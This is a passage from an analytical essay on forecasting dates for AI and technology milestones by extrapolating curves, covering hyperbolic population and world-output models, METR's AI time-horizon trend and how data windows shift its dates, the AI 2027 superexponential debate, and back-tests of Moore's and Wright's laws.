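The date can move by decades even when the curve remains a hyperbola. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year the curve reaches infinity, and got decent fits to the data up to 2000 with all three, using slightly different exponents. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the formula, finds a reasonably good fit with a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

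Yakovenko's own fit puts the infinity in 2030 and uses only the years 1700 to 2000. Since the population has fallen below this hyperbola in the present century, he replaces the infinity with a smooth peak:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²).

The 32 keeps the denominator above zero near 2030 but hardly matters far from that date, where the curve is almost a hyperbola. The curve fits the World Bank's figures up to 2023, when the population was 8.06 billion, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030.

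But the formula is symmetrical, so population must fall after the peak as fast as it rose beforehand. It would drop to 5.82 billion by 2062, a loss of about 75 million people a year. That decline comes from Yakovenko's choice of curve, as the data contain no decline. The curve also puts the fastest percentage growth in about 1998, about 30 years too late. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths instead of fitting one curve to the total, expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

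### World output and the year 2047

World output has also accelerated over the long run. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman studied estimates of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, since 10,000 BCE. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years.

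Earlier researchers had usually fitted a smooth curve and treated each departure from it as a separate error. Roodman objects that shocks have lasting effects. If an epidemic delays an invention by a thousand years, all later growth starts from a lower level. He therefore built the shocks into the growth process. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is world output. The first term is growth that rises with the size of the economy, and δ covers steady influences such as the wearing out of equipment. Because the shocks are random, the model gives a range of possible paths with a probability for each, and Roodman chose the values of s, B and δ that made the actual path most likely. His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%.

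Starting from output in 2019, the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it never does. That probability leaves out the chance that the equation will stop applying, as the population formula did. Roodman contrasts the result with a more usual forecast, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. On that forecast, the economy of 2047 would be at most about twice its 2019 size.

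The model's fit to history is also too close to be fully reassuring. Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth would. One possible reason is that estimates of ancient output are smoother than actual output was.

### What does an infinite forecast mean?

Roodman agrees that output cannot become infinite, because that would break the laws of physics. He argues that the result is still informative, because steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Standard economic models produce steady growth only by assuming that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If all inputs depend on reinvested output, growth almost never stays steady.

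Roodman illustrates this with two simulations of an economy that needs technology, capital, population and skills. Population starts at 1 in both. The other three inputs start at 0.03117 in one simulation and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy explodes around 1800, a date Roodman chose the starting value to produce, and the second never escapes poverty. Since a 0.3% difference in starting values decides whether there is an explosion, such a theory can make an explosion plausible without giving a reliable date for it.

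The main argument against the extrapolation is that growth at the technological frontier has been steady for a long time. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. As countries grew richer, families became smaller, a change called the demographic transition, and extra output no longer led to more people. On this account, the fall in fertility that made the population formula fail also interrupted the feedback behind Roodman's curve.

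Davidson asks whether advanced AI could cause "explosive" growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible cause of another large increase in output. Using 2047 as a date for human-level AI is therefore circular. The long-run trend can resume only if something restores the old acceleration, and the trend itself is not evidence that AI will do so by a particular year.

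Roodman also thinks the growth could end in collapse. In an earlier draft, he notes that if the model lets economic activity affect natural resources, the infinities disappear and an explosion can lead to an implosion. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This conclusion is easier to defend than a forecast for 2047, but it is too broad to date anything.

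Other economists doubt that an exponential is even the right starting point. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They found that across countries and periods it rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that assuming constant amounts gives better long-term forecasts. A quantity that now grows by 2% a year takes about 116 years to increase tenfold if the percentage stays constant, but 450 years if the yearly amount does.

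### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes much the same history without a hyperbola. He fits two million years of world output with a few exponentials, each with its own doubling time:

y = a₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice and later dominate the total. For example, an activity that begins as a millionth of a nearly constant economy and doubles every year will match the rest of the economy in about 20 years. Hanson identifies three main growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. He also tries a more flexible way of combining them, which allows for the possibility that farming replaced hunting but industry added to farming.

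In Hanson's results, each growth mode increased world output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continued, a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. Dividing the most recent doubling time of 19 years by a hundred gives about ten weeks, though Hanson's estimate depends on his fitted values.

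Hanson says only that the data "weakly" suggest this, and his caution is justified, since three modes provide just two transitions from which to predict a third. His model explains the present better than Roodman's, because steady growth in rich countries is expected in the middle of an industrial mode but is an anomaly for a hyperbola. However, his model gives a much vaguer date. The fit gives a period of about a century for the next transition, and growth before it need not show any sign that it is near.

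Roodman remarks that extending Hanson's reasoning through a cascade of ever-faster growth modes would lead to a singularity after all. But Hanson's data do not require such a cascade, so a forecaster would have to assume that every mode is followed by a faster one.

### Eight centuries of small arms

A similar choice between smooth acceleration and separate exponentials arises with an actual technology, infantry weapons. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) examined more than 120 weapons that a single foot soldier could use, from the medieval longbow to the modern assault rifle. No single characteristic improved regularly over the whole period. Projectile kinetic energy, for example, rose and fell.

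The researchers, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, therefore combined four characteristics into one measure by multiplying muzzle velocity, effective range, projectile mass and rate of fire, each raised to a power. They chose the powers and the growth curve together to get the best match between the measure and the date of each weapon. They tried five curves, and the table gives the results for three. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and the last column is the average error in three tests of forecasting later weapons from earlier ones.

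| Curve | R² | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 0.942 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponential, whose growth rate rises steadily with time | 0.955 | 11.2% |
| Two exponentials, with a break in 1832 | 0.961 | 15.3% |

A single exponential fits well by ordinary standards. Kott and colleagues reject it mainly because it raises the rate of fire to a power of only 0.02, which implies that rate of fire hardly matters, even though gunmakers had worked for centuries to increase it. They prefer the quadratic curve for its simplicity and smaller forecast error, and they warn that assuming a single exponential "can be misleading".

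The two curves differ only slightly in fit but give very different dates. On the quadratic curve, the measure's doubling time was about 180 years in 1300, 30 years in 1800 and 23 years in 2000. A single exponential with the same values in 1200 and 2015 would have a constant doubling time of about 45 years. The measure would improve a hundredfold on its 2015 level by about 2150 on the quadratic curve and by about 2310 on the exponential.

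Relying on either date would be unwise. Kott and colleagues designed their measure to follow a regular curve, so their design accounts for some of its regularity, and they leave open whether it represents performance. The data also don't establish that growth sped up continuously. The curve with two exponentials has the highest R² and scores best on a test that penalizes extra parameters, although its forecasts were worse. The researchers took its 1832 break from an earlier historical study. The percussion cap and the Minié ball, a bullet that made rifles quicker to load, arrived in the same period. If that curve is right, small arms have improved at a constant percentage rate since 1832, and a forecaster has no reason to expect the doubling time to shrink again without another break of the same kind.

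## How far does the date move when the data window or the measure changes?

Two forecasters who agree on the type of curve can still get dates years apart, because the doubling time depends on which years of data they fit and the starting level depends on what they measure. The best-documented case is a series on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. If only the years of data used for the fit change, the date at which this series reaches a year of human work moves by about two and a half years.

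### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR first needs a length for each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable human time, it relies mostly on expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-curve to the results:

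P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds on half the tasks, whatever the value of β. If β is 0.6, it succeeds on about 70% of tasks a quarter as long as h and about 30% of tasks four times as long as h.

The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, fit a straight line to the points, and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

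A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

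### One series, three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave doubling times for three data windows. The latest model it covered, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A 167-hour working month is 5.0 doublings above that level and a 2,000-hour working year is 8.6, which gives these dates.

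| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

All three lines come from the same series, and the later windows are subsets of the first. The earliest and latest dates are 17 months apart for the working month and 30 months apart for the working year.

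Sampling error adds to the spread of dates. For the data since 2023, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, so the trend would reach tasks one working year long between May 2028 and September 2029.

The choice of tasks matters about as much. On the original 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures gives November 2029 for a horizon of one working year, almost eleven months later than the new tasks give for the same window. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 196.5-day figure combines old results for the early models with new results for the later ones.

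### What did later models score?

METR has since measured several stronger models. The table compares its results with the three lines, each starting from 320 minutes in late November 2025.

| Model | 196.5-day line | 130.8-day line | 88.6-day line | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), March 2026 | 8.3 hours | 10.5 hours | 14.4 hours | at least 16 hours |
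| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours | about 40 hours |

The first two results are above even the steepest line, but they are weak evidence. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it can do, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. He concludes that the apparent speed-up in those months could be a statistical artefact.

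The enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR (2026) examined these choices in a March note on modelling assumptions, after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting. A penalty term had made every fitted S-curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, so it delays a date by one to two months, depending on the trend line. The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's corrected horizon as about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3. The correction also flattens the trend slightly, since the penalty had tended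 to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

Other defensible choices matter more. Excluding the tasks that METR has published cuts the Opus 4.6 horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The estimated horizon can fall even when the model performs better. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

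Errors in the human times also inflate the top of the scale, because the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length someone overestimated. A rough correction for this, combined with leaving out the published tasks, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the same figure METR published for the previous model in January. The comparison is unfair to Opus 4.6, since the same adjustments might lower the older model's figure too, but it shows how little we can rely on the February result.

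The September result has better support because METR had prepared longer tasks by then. METR published the new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach a working month in April 2027 and a working year in May 2028. Both dates fall between those of the two faster lines. The seven-month line now looks clearly too slow, since it doesn't reach 40 hours until June 2027.

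The doubling time also seems less sensitive to errors in the data than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift the date by 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months on the three lines. A bias that remains untested is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, their times would understate how long those tasks are, and the true doubling time would be different.

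Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. They found almost no rise in difficulty between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This supports the claim of faster growth, because the leading models' time horizons doubled more quickly over the harder stretch. On the published figures, the models took about 21 months to go from 4 to 40 minutes, at roughly 190 days per doubling, and under 12 months to go from 40 to 320 minutes, at roughly 120 days per doubling.

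### The risk of choosing a window after seeing the data

A short window gives a less reliable slope for two reasons. It contains fewer models, and they are closer together in time, so one odd result tilts the line further. If models arrive at a steady rate of k a year and σ is the typical error of one measurement, expressed in doublings, then over a window of W years the standard error of the slope is roughly

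SE ≈ σ · √12 / (√k · W^1.5).

Halving the window therefore makes the error 2.8 times as large. Suppose the true doubling time is 196 days, four leading models appear each year, and each measured horizon is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 95% of cases, a six-year window would give a doubling time between about 180 and 210 days, and a two-year window would give one between 140 and 320 days. For a one-year window, the range would run from a doubling time of 95 days to no growth.

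These ranges apply only if the forecaster fixed the window in advance. A forecaster who tries several starting years and reports the most striking result has several chances to be misled by noise, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for the search. The window can also be chosen innocently, because people look for a recent acceleration when the latest points are high, which is when chance errors are most likely to have pushed them up.

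By this formula, the 88.6-day doubling time is too short to be random scatter around a 196-day trend. But the formula assumes that each model's error is independent, even though all the models take the same test. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the new tasks alone account for 20 days of the difference between the windows.

A safer test is to fit the line to early data and compare it with models released afterwards. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this, fitting the line to models released before coding agents took off. It also follows METR and leaves out models with a horizon above 16 hours. The rule makes sense because those measurements are unreliable, but it removes models for scoring highly, which tends to make recent growth look slower.

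### The risk of keeping an old window

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows the opposite mistake. In January she extrapolated the trend from 2019 to 2025 and got a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". She did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, and later results support her, because GPT-6 Astra reached about her 80th percentile four months early.

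Long data windows average over any changes that occurred within them. If companies changed how they build AI in 2024, data from 2019 describe a process that no longer exists, and adding more of those data makes the estimate more precise but not more relevant. Which window is sensible then depends on whether the change was real, which is hard to determine from the horizon data alone.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, provides a partial check. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up in April 2024 to about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the time horizon would have doubled every seven or eight months before April 2024 and every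 four months afterwards, close to METR's figures for the long and short windows.

The agreement makes a real change around 2024 more likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the index covers many of the same models and the conversion comes from METR's results. Epoch AI also located its break by looking at the data. But the faster rate has lasted, with the best score rising from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. A lucky run of models in 2024 would not have kept that rate up for two more years.

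The index also shows that whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. For the same models, the score rises along a nearly straight line while the horizon doubles repeatedly. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can establish that capability itself grows exponentially. He seems to be right, but predicting a date requires only a stable trend in something measurable and a threshold on the same scale.

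### A jump or a steeper line?

The same problem has already appeared with newer data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied whether Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving them faster than before. Its central estimate, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

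That ratio depends on both the earlier and later windows. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like an acceleration.

The date also depends on which models go into the fit. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different subsets and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points quite well.

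A jump and a steeper slope affect a forecast date very differently. With 8.6 doublings to a working year at 131 days each, a jump worth one doubling brings the date forward by 131 days, while a slope 1.63 times as steep shortens every doubling and brings it forward by about 430 days. The two are hardest to tell apart just after the change, when there are few later points and people most want a new forecast.

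Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. This is consistent with the ECI, where the top score across all companies has shown no comparable speed-up since 2025.

### The dispute over the curve in *AI 2027*

Some forecasters think that any fixed doubling time will prove too long. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, drew on a forecast that gave a large probability to superexponential growth in the time horizon, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

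The authors had two main reasons. Growth already seemed to have sped up in 2024, and they argued that each increase in task length demands fewer new skills than the last. An AI that can do a one-day task may lack much of what a one-week project requires, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, but one that can manage a one-year project probably needs little more for a two-year project. And if AI ever matches people at tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit, which steady doubling can never produce.

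If the first doubling takes T, then n doublings take

T · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T · (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The doubling times add up to no more than 10T, where T is the first doubling time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T. With T = 131 days from November 2025, the horizon reaches a working year in January 2028, eleven months sooner than with a constant doubling time, and becomes infinite in June 2029.

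In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the starting level barely affects this model's date. If today's horizon in the example above were a thousand times shorter, at about 19 seconds, the working-year horizon would arrive more than three and a half years later under constant doubling, but only eleven months later under the superexponential curve. If it were a million times shorter, the superexponential date would still be April 2029. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10% and very little on what AI can do now. titotal also showed that the curve matched METR's past data poorly when run backwards, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show their model's curve.

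Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still gave superexponential growth substantial weight. He relied mainly on the argument about skills, which concerns very long tasks, so the curve's poor fit to the era of one-minute tasks does not refute it. That reply is fair, but if the past data cannot count against the curve, they cannot support it either, and the 10% is then a judgment presented as a trend.

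METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, but those data ended in March 2025, before most of the recent rapid growth. The fall in the doubling time from about 200 days to about 100 could reflect either a gradual decline or a single break in 2024.

The *AI 2027* curve has been too fast so far, by an amount that varies between measurements but is less than it appeared in 2025. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) noted that the curve predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. He doubted that any model would be eight times better within the year, and he was right. But Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve. By November 2026 the curve had reached tasks that take months, while the best models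 METR had measured were at about a week, on the easier standard of 50% success.

### Success half the time or four times in five

METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate by convention. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this is a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. On the older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is almost eleven times as long, a difference of 3.4 doublings.

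In the fitted curve, the 50% and 80% horizons are 2/β doublings apart. If β stays about the same from model to model, both horizons grow at the same rate, and requiring 80% success adds a fixed delay. METR finds very similar trends for both. Starting from an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025, the three doubling times give an 80% horizon of one working year in November 2028, March 2030 or June 2032. These dates are ten months to almost two years later than those for 50% success.

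The March correction raised 80% horizons, so the fitting mistake caused some of that gap. But the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is still much the same after the correction, with horizons of 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon remains much more uncertain. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double it for recent models while lowering the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

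Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%, and the data give almost no guidance at that level. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The 99% horizon would then be about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 6 doublings. METR's logistic curve, with the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons, makes it about 2,600 times shorter, or 11 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by a little over two years in the first model and four in the second. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could determine the result.

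### Which tasks count?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and most involve software. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons in science questions, contest mathematics and programming were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Other kinds of work are further behind, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An ability whose horizon is a hundredth as long as software's, but grows at the same rate, would reach any given level one and a half to three and a half years later.

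Even within software and AI research, real work differs from the benchmark. Naam compares the benchmark trend with records OpenAI and Google have published of how their staff use AI. He estimates that the 80%-success time horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous requests, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 15 months at the fastest of METR's rates and almost three years at the slowest.

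Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times newcomers to a task, while a company's own researchers know the code and might need only a tenth of the time. The records also include requests that no one could have carried out, and Naam's adjustment for them is a guess.

He also argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Unless researchers had started to hand over easier work, the length of task that agents could complete at a 23% success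 rate more than doubled in seven months.

Some tasks are not on the trend yet. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have mostly used reinforcement learning to train models in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. A forecaster who uses the software trend to date human-level AI has to assume that these abilities will arrive on the same schedule, or add a delay that no one has measured.

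## How long do technology trends hold in tests on past data?

Back-tests are better evidence for extrapolation than a close fit to past data, because a curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. In a back-test, researchers use a fixed rule and only the data available in some past year to forecast later years, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Tests on dozens of technologies show that exponential cost trends have given useful forecasts for up to about 20 years, with errors that grow in a fairly regular way. Kurzweil published his 2045 date 40 years ahead, and the experts who gave Müller and Bostrom the 2050 date were forecasting almost as far ahead.

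### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most of these tests use one of two rules. Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, meant Moore's law only for chips, but forecasters have since generalized it to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If p is the cost of one unit and g is the yearly rate of improvement, then

ln p = constant − g · t.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. Here cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If Z is the number of units ever made, then

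ln p = constant − w · ln Z.

The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that w is 0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of cumulative production then multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), a cut of 23%.

The rules have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government can bring costs down sooner by paying for more production, while under Moore's law costs fall on schedule whatever anyone makes. Which is right is hard to tell from past data, because lower prices also increase sales, and because production itself tends to grow exponentially. If ln Z rises by r a year, Wright's law becomes

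ln p = constant − w · r · t,

which is Moore's law with g = w · r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and it works well in practice. Cumulative production of solar modules grew by 0.318 a year in log terms, and 0.38 × 0.318 is 0.121, the same as the yearly fall in cost that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

### Which rule forecasts better?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six rules for forecasting technology costs. They collected inflation-adjusted costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting year, they fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

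Wright's law made the best forecasts. Moore's law was close behind, though slightly worse at long horizons. A rule based only on the current year's production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. With series this short, an extra parameter mostly fits noise. Newer methods that combine several models, some using machine learning, may do better, but Tsai and colleagues concluded from their review that there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

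Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. They also grew at an increasing pace as the horizon lengthened. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error of a factor of five.

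Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so using it to predict the cost in a given year requires knowing how much manufacturers will make. In their own back-test of 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues supplied the actual later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one rule missed by a lot, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction. Moore's law is therefore about as good for dating a technology, and it needs no separate forecast of production.

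### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015) wanted to know in advance how large the error of such a forecast would be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* they treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by g on average, plus or minus a random shock of typical size σ. The usual method of fitting a line through all the data assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk they don't, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. (Roodman made much the same change to the model of world output.)

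To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and continue it from the latest data point. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- The future brings τ new shocks. If they are independent, their variances add up to σ²τ.
- The estimated rate is itself an average over m shocks, so it has a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster repeats that error in each of τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m.

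The total is

variance of the forecast error = σ² (τ + τ²/m).

The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data series. At longer horizons, the error in the estimated rate is larger. More data reduces that error but doesn't affect the other part.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They deliberately used only six years of data (m = 5) for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The main reason seems to be that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less often. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's. Over long horizons this multiplies the variance by about

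(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

With θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the real ones well at almost every horizon. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it gave that match. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25, which gives a factor of 1.5. The higher value probably also makes up for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for trends that changed partway through. It is still the better practical guide to the size of errors.

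Using older data also made forecasts more accurate. When Farmer and Lafond fitted trends to 16 yearly changes instead of 4, the errors shrank by about as much as they would if the underlying rate were constant. For METR's time horizons, by contrast, a forecaster who used all the data since 2019 got a trend that was too slow. Cost trends in manufacturing seem to change less abruptly, so long windows are the safer default for them.

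### How large is the error in the date?

Dividing the error in log cost by the yearly improvement g turns it into an approximate error in years. As an illustration, take a technology that improves by 0.35 a year in log terms, so that its performance per dollar doubles every two years. Let σ be 0.2, and suppose a forecaster has 20 years of data and looks 40 years ahead. The variance is

0.2² × (40 + 40²/20) = 0.04 × 120 = 4.8.

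For a 40-year forecast, the typical error is the square root of the variance, about 2.2 log units, or a factor of nine in cost. Dividing by the trend's slope of 0.35 log units per year gives an error of about 6 years in the date. Correcting for correlated shocks with θ = 0.63 raises the error to about 8.5 years. This is one standard deviation, so roughly a third of such forecasts would miss by more.

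The assumed noise is also a little low for a technology that improves so quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have noisier trends, with σ roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76g. For g = 0.35, that gives σ = 0.29 and an error of about 12 years in the date. Because noise rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, a fast trend does not give a much more precise date than a slow one.

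The next table applies the corrected formula to five of the series that Lafond and colleagues analysed. The last two columns give one standard deviation.

| Series | Yearly improvement, g | Noise, σ | Years of data | Date error, 20 years ahead | Date error, 40 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 38 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.31 | 19 | 5 years | 8 years |
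| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 37 | 7 years | 11 years |
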